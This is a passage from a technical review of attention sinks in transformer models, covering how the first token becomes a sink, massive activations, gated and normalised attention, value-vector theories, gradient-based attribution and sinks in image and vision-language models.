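The proofs apply to stacks of single-head attention layers without feed-forward layers or residual connections. In a full transformer, a feed-forward layer might later cancel an unwanted output, so the theorems don't prove that every language model needs sinks. But some heads in real models behave much as the task requires. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token the shortest. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama-2-7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

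### How a model marks the first token

Heads throughout the network must be able to identify the first token, whatever word it is, to use it as a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama-2-7B, starting from causal masking. Because of the mask, a head's output at the first position is a single value vector, while at later positions it is an average of several. Averaging reduces variation, so the first token's output is unusually far from the mean.

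The feed-forward part of layer 1 then amplifies this difference. One of its neurons, number 7,890, has exceptionally large weights and responds strongly to the first token but hardly at all to the others. The neuron's output goes mainly to a few entries of the token's vector, which become massive activations. These sharply increase the vector's length, and the sink appears in layer 2.

In the last step, layer 2 turns this large vector into a suitable key. It first normalises its input with RMSNorm, but the largest entry of the first token's vector, number 2,533, is still about 260 times the average entry. The vector therefore points almost entirely along one coordinate, so its key in each head is approximately a constant times one row of that head's key matrix. In many heads, this row points the same way as most queries. The head computes the value vector from the same input, so training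 can shorten the sink's value vector by shrinking one row of the value matrix, with little effect on other tokens.

Li and colleagues tested the start of this chain by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and that token became a new sink. They could also create a sink there by moving the token's attention output vector further from the mean, but not by only making the vector longer. Both interventions also worked in Llama-3-8B.

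Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had already described a similar two-stage process in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. The first attention layer separates the first token from the rest, and a few neurons then make its vector much longer. Setting those neurons to zero greatly reduced the vector's length. The researchers also found that the model processes long runs of a repeated word as if they were the first token, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector. As the run grows, the last repetition becomes indistinguishable from the same word appearing alone.

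When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a text consisting of one repeated token, the first token's sink rate fell from 99% to zero, because all the tokens had massive activations and shared the attention. In GPT2-XL it fell only from 77% to 62%, because GPT-2 models add a learned position vector to each token, which distinguishes the first token even when all the tokens are the same.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how the smallest GPT-2 model uses that position vector. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned bias *b* to its queries. The pre-softmax score therefore contains the term *b* · *k<sub>j</sub>*, which depends on the attended token but is the same for every attending token. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first token's position vector into a vector with massive activations. These fall on the entries that the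 key matrix and query bias together weight most strongly, so *b* · *k<sub>j</sub>* becomes very large for the first token.

The table shows how much attention the first token received after each change to the model. The figures are averages over layers 4 to 11 and over the second half of each 40-token text.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
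| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the first two position vectors after the feed-forward step | 0.035 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the 3 columns of the key matrix that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero 3 random columns of the key matrix | 0.563 |

The first token's position vector is essential to the sink, but the word there makes almost no difference. Without the query bias, the first token still receives a quarter of the attention, compared with about 3% if each token spread its attention evenly. So the query bias explains only part of the sink, even in GPT-2.

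Other models form sinks without these parts. Many have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 20% in a model with no position information beyond the causal mask. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds sinks from whatever components are available. A change that removes the sink from one trained model may therefore fail in another. The sink also doesn't have to form at the first token. When Gu and colleagues always placed the same token second or third in the training texts, the sink formed at that token.

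Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations arise in a single layer of each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, much later than in Llama-2-7B. RMSNorm amplifies the first token's vector more than the others, and the feed-forward part of the layer then increases its size by a factor of several hundred. The residual connections carry the result through the later layers almost unchanged, and sinks appear from the next layer on. The first token's vector also has nearly the same direction whatever the text, even though Qwen3-4B adds no special token at the start. The keys and values computed from it are therefore nearly constant, as the key-bias theory requires. These findings don't explain why training makes the activations so large, which Chen and colleagues address in their account of gradient sinks.

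### Giving heads another way to stay idle

If sinks exist because a softmax head cannot otherwise do nothing, they should disappear when the architecture provides an alternative. A simple option is to add 1 to the softmax's denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights can then sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. They trained three models with 160 million parameters: one with the ordinary softmax, one with this version, and one with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. The table gives each model's perplexity on a long book when the cache holds 1,024 tokens in total.

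| Model | One initial token kept | Four initial tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token was enough by itself, but adding 1 to the denominator didn't remove the need for other initial tokens. This may be because the added 1 acts as a sink whose score is always zero. To leave 90% of the attention unused in a text with 1,000 equally relevant tokens, a head would have to lower every token's score to about −9.1. A learned key avoids this problem because its score can vary with the query.

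Gu and colleagues tested a learned key with a value of zero, which works as a learned sink term in the softmax. It removed the sink from the first token completely. The heads still put much of their attention on the learned key, but this key isn't part of the text, so a heatmap of the real tokens has no bright first column and its rows sum to less than 1. Models with the learned key had no massive activations, while models with a learned sink token developed them on that token.

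Gated attention instead acts after the softmax. The gate *γ<sub>i</sub>* depends on the token's vector *x<sub>i</sub>* and multiplies the head's output entry by entry:

$$\tilde o_i = \gamma_i \odot o_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W x_i)$$

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with such a gate had no attention sink. This held for both dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and Qwen3-Next, a production model, has since adopted the design. The reduction was smaller in the marker experiments described earlier. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* also finds that the gate shrinks some parts of the output more than others. In a model with 1 billion parameters,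 after the outputs were standardised, patterns closely related to the sink kept 74% of their strength, while unrelated patterns kept 95%.

A gated attention head can attend strongly to a real word while its gate is almost closed, so a large attention weight can be misleading even without a sink. Attention times gradient corrects for this. The gradient with respect to *o<sub>i</sub>* passes back through the gate, so a gate close to zero makes every product at that position small.

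Li and colleagues removed most of the sink while keeping the softmax. Their method, head-wise RMSNorm, rescales each head's output to a standard size so that the first position no longer stands out. In four training runs of models with 152 million parameters, the average loss on new text fell from 2.781 to 2.742, and the largest entry of the first token's vector fell from 83 to 34 times the average entry. They take this as support for their account of how the first token becomes an outlier, but the surplus-attention theory predicts the same result. With the rescaling, a head can no longer keep its output small by attending to a sink with a short value vector.

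Removing normalisation altogether worked less well in their experiments. The model with unnormalised sigmoid attention had much weaker sinks, but it learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than the ordinary model. Shi and colleagues tried a milder change. Before the attention layer, they masked some of the entries that RMSNorm amplifies most. This weakened the sinks in Qwen3-4B without removing them and raised the scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Full-strength sinks therefore don't seem essential, although the gains are small.

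### What the theories predict about the value vector

Su and colleagues list the limits of the softmax, outlier circuits and implicit attention bias among the main types of explanation for sinks. Most of these explanations are compatible because they address different questions. Surplus attention explains why a softmax head needs a sink, and the key-bias theory describes what the sink does inside the head. Over-mixing explains why idle heads could benefit the whole network. The work on causal masking and massive activations explains how heads find the first token. Researchers do disagree about whether sinks always let a head do nothing or sometimes supply information.

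*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two cases. In a no-op sink, the value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast sink, the value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Both kinds of sink look the same in an attention map. The table compares what each theory implies.

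| Theory | The sink's value vector |
|---|---|
| Surplus attention | Harmless to the output, most simply by being short |
| Key bias | Close to zero |
| Over-mixing | Little affected by the text, but not necessarily short |
| Ran-Milo's task | Equal to the default output, which is zero |
| Broadcast | Of ordinary length, and possibly different for each text |

For a no-op sink, Fesser and colleagues prove how short the value vector must be. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*. Then

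$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

When a head gives most of its attention to the sink and outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be short, because the other tokens have too little attention to cancel more than a little of its contribution. For example, if the sink has 90% of the attention, the output has a length of at most 0.05 and the longest value vector has a length of 1, the sink's value vector can be no longer than (0.05 + 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17. In small models trained on a task that required a head to output zero for some tokens, the sink's value vector shrank almost to nothing. In small models trained to copy information from one token to all the others, it was as long as the other tokens' value vectors.

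The over-mixing theory doesn't require a short value vector. The first token cannot take in information from later tokens, so attending to it never mixes them together, and a long value vector would work too if it were the same in every text. But when Gu and colleagues lengthened the extra key's value vector, which did not weaken its protection against mixing, the models stopped using the key. This suggests that models need a sink that adds little, though the ones tested had only 60 million parameters.

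Gating should affect no-op and broadcast sinks differently, since it gives heads a way to do nothing but no new way to share information. Fesser and colleagues confirmed this in image models, where gating eliminated the no-op sinks they detected and increased the number of broadcast sinks. A gated model without no-op sinks may therefore still have broadcast sinks.

Attention times gradient should be small for a no-op sink whatever the next word is, but for a broadcast sink it can vary with the next word. It can also be large for a sink whose value vector is long but the same in every text, even though that sink carries no information about the text.

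## Whether the first token contributes to the output

The usual argument for discounting a sink is that its value vector is short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone examined whether such a short vector still affects the output, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the first token's value vector points against those of the other tokens, and that the model predicts text less well without it.

### Contribution weights

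A contribution weight measures what share of a layer's output comes from one token. Let *o<sub>i</sub>* now be the layer's output at position *i*, summed over all heads, and let *ṽ<sub>j</sub>* be the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

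A token's contribution is positive if the token pushes toward the output and negative if it pushes against the output. The weights of all tokens in all heads add up to 1.

Attention times gradient has the same form but projects the value vector onto the gradient instead of the output. If *G<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of *L* with respect to the layer's output, the product is *a<sub>ij</sub>*(*G<sub>i</sub>* · *ṽ<sub>j</sub>*). The two measures are identical when *L* is the natural logarithm of the output's length, because the gradient is then *o<sub>i</sub>*/‖*o<sub>i</sub>*‖². A contribution weight therefore measures contribution to the layer's own output and doesn't depend on which next word is being explained, whereas the product can differ for every next word. This is because a large part of the output may have little effect on later layers, while a small part has a strong effect.

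Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), is closer to the product. It weights the entries of the value vectors by the gradient of the next word's raw score with respect to the attention output.

### The first token's share

On educational web text, the first token received 70.8% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but supplied only 14.2% of the output. The paper lists the same figures for a model with 3 billion parameters, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63.2% of the attention and supplied 24.3% of the output.

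A share of 14.2% is still large for one token. In a text of 500 tokens, the other 499 would average about 0.17% each, roughly 80 times less. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also finds many heads in which the sink makes the largest contribution more often than any other position. This was the most common type of head in some of the models studied.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone then measured how well the factors predict the contribution weight, both individually and multiplied together. In each case, they fitted a straight line and calculated the share of the variance in the contribution weight that it explained.

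| Factors | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention alone explains 8% of the variance in contribution for the first token and 45% for the others. The figures for a set of mathematics problems were almost the same. Without knowing the direction of the value vector, one can therefore infer little from the amount of attention about the size of the first token's contribution, or even its sign. Attention still affects the contribution, since it is one of the factors in the formula.

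### How the first token cancels the others

In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the first token's value vector and a later token's is about −0.2, compared with about 0.2 between the value vectors of two later tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also found negative cosines between the first token's value vector and those of later tokens in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, with medians between −0.1 and −0.2.

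Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that this opposition is useful. A head gives small amounts of attention to many irrelevant tokens. Because their value vectors partly share a direction, their contributions add up to an unwanted push in that direction. The sink's value vector points partly the other way, and although it is short, its large attention weight lets it cancel much of the push.

The cancellation affects how the length of a head's output depends on the sink's attention. Let α be the sink's attention weight, *v*₁ its value vector, and *w* the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their attention after renormalisation. The head's output is α*v*₁ + (1 − α)*w*, and its squared length is

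$$\lVert o\rVert^2 = \alpha^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,v_1\cdot w + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of *w* and its dot product with *v*₁ stay roughly constant within a head as α changes. The squared length is then a quadratic in α, with its minimum at

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - v_1\cdot w}{\lVert w - v_1\rVert^2}$$

If *v*₁ and *w* point in opposing directions, the output is always shortest at a value of α below 1, where the other tokens still have a little attention and the sink cancels them best. As α rises further, there is less to cancel, and the sink's vector makes the output longer again. The measured outputs were shortest at intermediate values of α. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the vectors oppose each other, because the minimum also lies below 1 when they are at right angles.

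For example, suppose *w* is (1, 0) and *v*₁ is (−0.1, 0.2). These invented vectors match the measured cosines if an ordinary value vector is ten times as long as the sink's and *w* averages many tokens. The last column gives the contribution weight calculated from the head's own output.

| Attention on the first token | Head's output | Length of the output | First token's contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
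| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 | (0.45, 0.10) | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| 0.70 | (0.23, 0.14) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | (0.032, 0.176) | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 1 | (−0.10, 0.20) | 0.22 | 1 |

The first token's contribution opposes the output when the token receives half of the attention. When its share rises to 0.88, it supplies most of the output, because little attention is left for the other tokens.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not test any gradient-based score. The next table shows the scores that the formula for attention times gradient gives for an attention weight of 0.88 and three possible gradients at the head's output.

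| Gradient | First token's product | Other tokens' products | Total | First token's score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.088 | 0.12 | 0.032 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.088 | −0.12 | −0.032 | 0.088 |
| (0, 1) | 0.176 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

With the first gradient, the sink cancels almost three-quarters of what the other tokens add. Clipping negative products to zero hides this, because the sink then gets the same score as a token that does nothing, and the other tokens' scores add up to almost four times the head's actual effect. With the opposite gradient, only the sink has a positive product, so a clipped map would highlight only the sink.

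Even the unclipped product measures only part of the sink's influence. With the first gradient, replacing the sink's value vector with zeros would raise the total from 0.032 to 0.12, while removing the sink and renormalising the remaining attention weights would raise it to 1. In this example, the sink reduces the other tokens' contribution mainly by taking up attention weight, and much less by offsetting their contribution with its own value vector.

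### Shrinking the first token's value vector

To test whether the short value vector matters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30, the layers with a sink. On 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. Setting the factor to zero is ablation without renormalisation, the intervention whose effect the product estimates. The result therefore contradicts the assumption that the sink adds nothing.

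It is less clear that perplexity rose because the cancellation stopped. As further evidence, Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that without the sink's value vector, the short head outputs all move into the cone of directions that contains 90% of ordinary value vectors. But this is nearly inevitable, because those outputs are then weighted sums of ordinary value vectors with positive weights. Later layers may instead have adapted to the sink's contribution during training, whatever its direction. Replacing the sink's value vector with another of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

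The product could miss this effect when *L* is the training loss. The slope of the loss at a factor of 1 equals the sum of the first token's products over all the heads and positions involved. Training stops near a point where small changes to the model no longer lower the average loss. The first token's value vector is almost the same in every text, so training can adjust its length nearly independently of the other tokens. The products should therefore average out to about zero, even though removing the vector harms the model. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't apply to the score of a single next word, for which the products need not cancel.

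The same paper's main removal tests left the sinks in place, identifying them as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the beginning-of-sequence token. An appendix reports tests in which sinks could also be removed. Ranking by attention removed the sinks first, and the models collapsed immediately. Performance declined more gradually with contribution weights, which rank sinks lower.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as evidence against attention weights, but the weights had correctly identified tokens that the models needed, which is what a comprehensiveness test rewards. The weights were misleading in suggesting that the meaning of those tokens mattered. In the opposite test, which removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early because it has several sinks and most of the scores ranked them low. Attention times gradient could fail in the same way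 if a sink's score were close to zero or clipped.

*One Token Is Enough* describes adding a sink token to diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The models improved even when the added token was a zero vector. If its value vector is also zero, its product is zero for every gradient, with or without clipping.

### A constant added to every token

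An earlier paper, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), split a head's output into the part from sinks and the part from all other tokens. The sinks' part was nearly identical at every position and for every text, so it acts as a constant bias added to the head's output.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tested this in Llama-2-7B by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left both practically unchanged. The model's performance therefore depends on these values but hardly on how they vary between texts. Setting them to zero also removes what attracts attention to the sink, so the drop in performance doesn't measure the contribution of the sink's value vector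 alone.

When the researchers gave a GPT-2 model an explicit bias, an extra learned key and value in each head, it no longer developed massive activations. Su and colleagues report that its attention sinks also disappeared.

The product treats such a constant as a contribution, because it compares the sink's value vector with zero. One could compare it with its average over many texts, *v̄<sub>j</sub>*, instead:

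$$a_{ij}\,\big(g_i\cdot (v_j - \bar v_j)\big)$$

This is close to zero for a constant sink. The ordinary product estimates the effect of removing the constant, while this version estimates whether the first token of this particular text made a difference. Someone who wants to know which words mattered needs the second estimate. Clipping the ordinary product doesn't provide it, because the product's sign depends on the gradient. A clipped map would show the same constant for some next words and hide it for others, which would wrongly suggest that the sink depends on the text.

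Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, applied the idea of a shared bias to omni-modal models, which process video, audio and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they strengthened the part of each head's output that lies along the sink's value vector, while keeping the output's length the same. Accuracy rose slightly on all three parts of a benchmark that tests whether a model imagines sounds or objects, such as from 80.1% to 80.8% on one. Attention to the sink also fell, which they attribute to the heads no longer having to attend to it to obtain the bias.

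A refined version of this method raised accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points, but most gains were below one point, and the researchers tuned the method's strength for each model. This is modest evidence that the direction of the sink's value vector matters.

In another experiment, Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. That attention went to other tokens instead, so this resembles ablation with renormalisation. The drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the sink, but not that losing the sink's value vector caused the drop.

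*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls only sinks with long value vectors "computationally active". The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this criterion is too strict. The model's first token has a short value vector, but that vector enters the output at almost every position in 29 layers.

### Removing the heads that attend to the first token

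If a head that attends mostly to the first token does nothing, removing it should not hurt the model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by their average attention to the first token and removed the highest-ranked ones. The table shows perplexity and average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, before and after removal.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
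|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 64.8% → 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 67.3% → 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 67.3% → 63.1% |

Accuracy held up well, but perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose sharply. Scores also fell more on tests that require longer answers. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B fell from 86% to 32% after losing the same 12.5% of its heads. Sink-heavy heads can therefore seem redundant when a model only has to choose among a few answers but still matter when it has to write a solution.

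Deleting a head removes the contributions of all its tokens, so the first-order estimate of the effect is minus the sum of their attention-times-gradient products. In the first row of the gradient table, that sum is 0.032 because the sink's −0.088 offsets most of the other tokens' 0.12. This head would be nearly redundant even though its sink affects the output. Clipping negative products to zero would hide this redundancy by raising the sum to 0.12.

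Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding attention heads that do nothing. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, choosing which heads to disable separately for each input. On average, they could disable more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original.

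For most models, the best indicator of an inactive head was the average length of its output relative to other heads in the same layer. Relying on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. A head can produce a short output without an extreme weight on the first token if it spreads its attention over several value vectors that are short or that cancel each other out.

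Yoo and colleagues found that heads with similar attention to the sink can have opposite effects on accuracy. Removing one head that gave the sink 76% of its attention raised accuracy by 0.9% and 0.5% on two parts of a benchmark. Removing another that gave it 78% lowered accuracy by 3.4% and 0.5%. They picked these examples after removing heads one by one, so chance could explain the smaller changes. The 3.4% drop is harder to reconcile with the view that all heads that attend mostly to the sink are idle.

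### Tokens that summarise earlier text

Some highly attended tokens may matter because they collect information. *Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied tokens that receive at least 0.03% of the attention from later tokens, using texts of 4,096 tokens. This threshold is only slightly above the average of 0.024%, so it includes many tokens that are not sinks in the usual sense. The most common were words and marks with little meaning of their own, such as "the", line breaks and, in deeper layers, apostrophes. These tokens spread their attention more widely over the earlier text than other tokens did.

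Wang and colleagues measured information flow with attention times gradient. They used the loss on the last 128 tokens of each text, averaged the products over each layer's heads, and took the absolute value. Links from ordinary tokens to highly attended tokens scored higher than links between other tokens, as did links from highly attended tokens to the prediction positions. The researchers infer that information flows from the text through the highly attended tokens to the prediction.

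The second comparison is partly circular because the tokens were selected for their high attention and then scored with a formula that includes attention. The first is stronger evidence because the tokens were selected based on the attention they received, not the attention they gave.

A test of the KV cache gave mixed support. It kept only the 256 most frequent kinds of token, plus the first four tokens of each text, which shortened the text by about half. Llama-3-8B's score hardly changed on a trivia test (90.3 to 89.4), but fell from 44.9 to 23.2 on questions that combine several documents and from 73.5 to 5.0 on a classification task. In the classification task, category names often received high attention, but the rule had deleted them because they are not common words.

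This explanation cannot apply to the first token of a causal model, because it has no earlier text to summarise. For a later token that holds a summary, judging by the formula, the product should be large whenever the summary affects the output, but the score goes to that token rather than to the words it summarises.

Clipping can also remove such a token. If *L* is a loss, as it is here, helpful tokens have negative products, so clipping would delete them and keep the harmful ones. Taking absolute values avoids this but no longer distinguishes helpful tokens from harmful ones. As with clipping, the order of the steps matters. Wang and colleagues average over the heads first, so products with opposite signs cancel, whereas *METER* (2026), a benchmark for causal reasoning, takes absolute values first, so their magnitudes add.

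## Image tokens that act as sinks

Image models have attention sinks too, usually on patches of plain background. Some of these tokens add almost nothing to the output, while others store information about the whole image or supply most of what an attention layer produces. Attention weights look alike in both cases, so image models are a good test of whether multiplying by the gradient distinguishes them.

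### Background patches and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta trained on unlabelled images. In its largest version, about 2% of patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and appeared as isolated bright spots in attention maps. Most of these patches closely resembled their neighbours, as patches in a uniform background do. The long vectors formed around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

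To find out what these vectors contained, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the final vector of a single token. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| What the classifier had to predict | Ordinary patch | Patch with a long vector | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Type of aircraft shown | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car shown | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
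| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

The long vectors had lost much of the information about their own patches and instead held information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models reuse redundant patches as storage. These patches are therefore closer to broadcast sinks than to no-op sinks.

The remedy was to give the model separate storage in the form of registers, extra learned tokens that it processes with every image and discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared, and one register was enough to remove the bright spots. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but the score of a method that finds objects from its patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset. *Vision Transformers Don’t Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports similar performance without retraining, by adding tokens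 to a trained model and activating the neurons that produce the long vectors at those tokens instead of at the patches.

A clean attention map can still mislead, because registers take part in the computation but don't appear in a map of the patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, [CLS] attended mostly to patches in the two smaller models and more to registers in the two larger ones. They then zeroed the attention to either the patches or the registers. The patches alone reproduced the structure of the [CLS] output almost perfectly in the smaller models, but in the largest model the registers alone came closer than the patches did. For one image, the patches' contribution was at a right angle to the layer's full output, so the clean map showed the source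 of a nearly irrelevant part of it.

The same study explains why registers can seem to contain no information about the image. In the largest model, the longest register vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. But a few very large entries dominate that figure, and normalisation shrinks them before the attention layer computes keys and values. So a token's hidden state can be almost the same for every image while its value vector still varies.

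### The gradient without the attention weight

*LeGrad* scores patches by the gradient at the attention weights and leaves out the weights themselves. In each layer *l*, it averages the tokens' output vectors and passes the average through the model's classifier, which gives a provisional class score *s*<sup>(l)</sup>. It then clips the negative gradients of this score and averages the rest:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{MHN}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial s^{(l)}}{\partial a_{ij}^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

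Grad-SAM's formula has the same form, but it multiplies each term by the attention weight and uses the model's final output in every layer.

LeGrad can therefore give a high score to a patch that the model hardly attends to. This helps outline an object, because two parts of the same dog can score equally even if the model attends to one a hundred times as much as the other. The product of attention and gradient is better for finding which part the model used.

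The results on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images with text, fit this distinction. The first two columns of numbers measure overlap with the correct region, and the last two give the area under the accuracy curve as patches are removed. TextSpan compares internal vectors with text and uses no gradients.

| Method | Outlining the main object | Locating named objects | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
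|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 43.8 | 0.9 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
| Rule of Chefer and colleagues | 47.5 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 49.3 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 52.8 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 48.4 | 14.0 | 52.3 |

LeGrad was far ahead at locating objects but only matched TextSpan in the removal tests. The scoring probably exaggerates its lead in the second column, because the test rescaled each map and counted everything above 0.5 as part of the object. A sink ten times as bright as the object pushes the object below this threshold, so the map scores almost nothing even if it ranks the other patches well.

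LeGrad also differs from the rule of Chefer and colleagues in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that leaving out the attention weight helped. Using provisional scores from every layer, instead of only the last layer's output, clearly did help. On a larger model, it lowered the area for highest-first removal from 20.0 to 15.2. Clipping lowered the same area from 16.8 to 15.2.

The claim that register tokens have near-zero gradients comes without measurements or a named model. It is unlikely to hold for the largest DINOv2 model, where registers supply much of the [CLS] output. Any class score that depends on that part of the output should have substantial gradients at the registers.

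Gradients also failed to remove background spots from the maps for SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. Every method that *LeGrad* tested, including its own, highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. To remove them, *LeGrad* had to compute a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and delete every location that scored above 0.8 in it. This resembles comparing a sink's value vector with its average over many inputs, but is cruder because it deletes the whole location, including anything specific to the prompt.

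### Sinks in models that read images and text

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and passes them to a language model along with the question. The language model already has a sink in the text, usually the first token. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B also act as sinks. The same few tokens, mostly in the background, received high attention whatever word the model was processing. They had massive activations in the same hidden-state dimensions as the first token, including dimension 2,533, which also marks the sink in Llama-2-7B.

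When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from receiving information from these image sinks, the model's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They then moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, to image tokens that were not sinks. Doing this in selected heads helped slightly, for example raising the score on one set of visual questions from 62.0 to 63.5. Doing it in all heads at once left the model unable to answer, with scores of zero.

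### Finding a visual sink by its key

The October 2026 study *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examined ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. It used V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, with a box marking the object in question. If *r<sub>j</sub>* is a token's share of the attention that the question gives to the image, and the image has *n* tokens, the token is a visual sink when

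$$n\,r_j \ge 100 \quad\text{and the token lies outside the box.}$$

The second condition keeps the object from counting as a sink. In an image of 3,300 tokens, a sink must receive at least 3% of the image's attention, while the average token receives 0.03%.

The study compared models at their peak layers, where visual sinks receive the largest share of attention (excluding the first quarter of each model's layers). In seven of the ten models, that share was above 15%. The language model seems to affect the share more than the image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24% of the attention to the image, respectively.

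Massive activations did not identify sinks in every family, so the researchers tried the direction of the key. They subtracted the average image key, *k̄*, from the token's key and from the text sink's key, *k<sub>t</sub>*, and took the cosine between the results:

$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar k\rVert}$$

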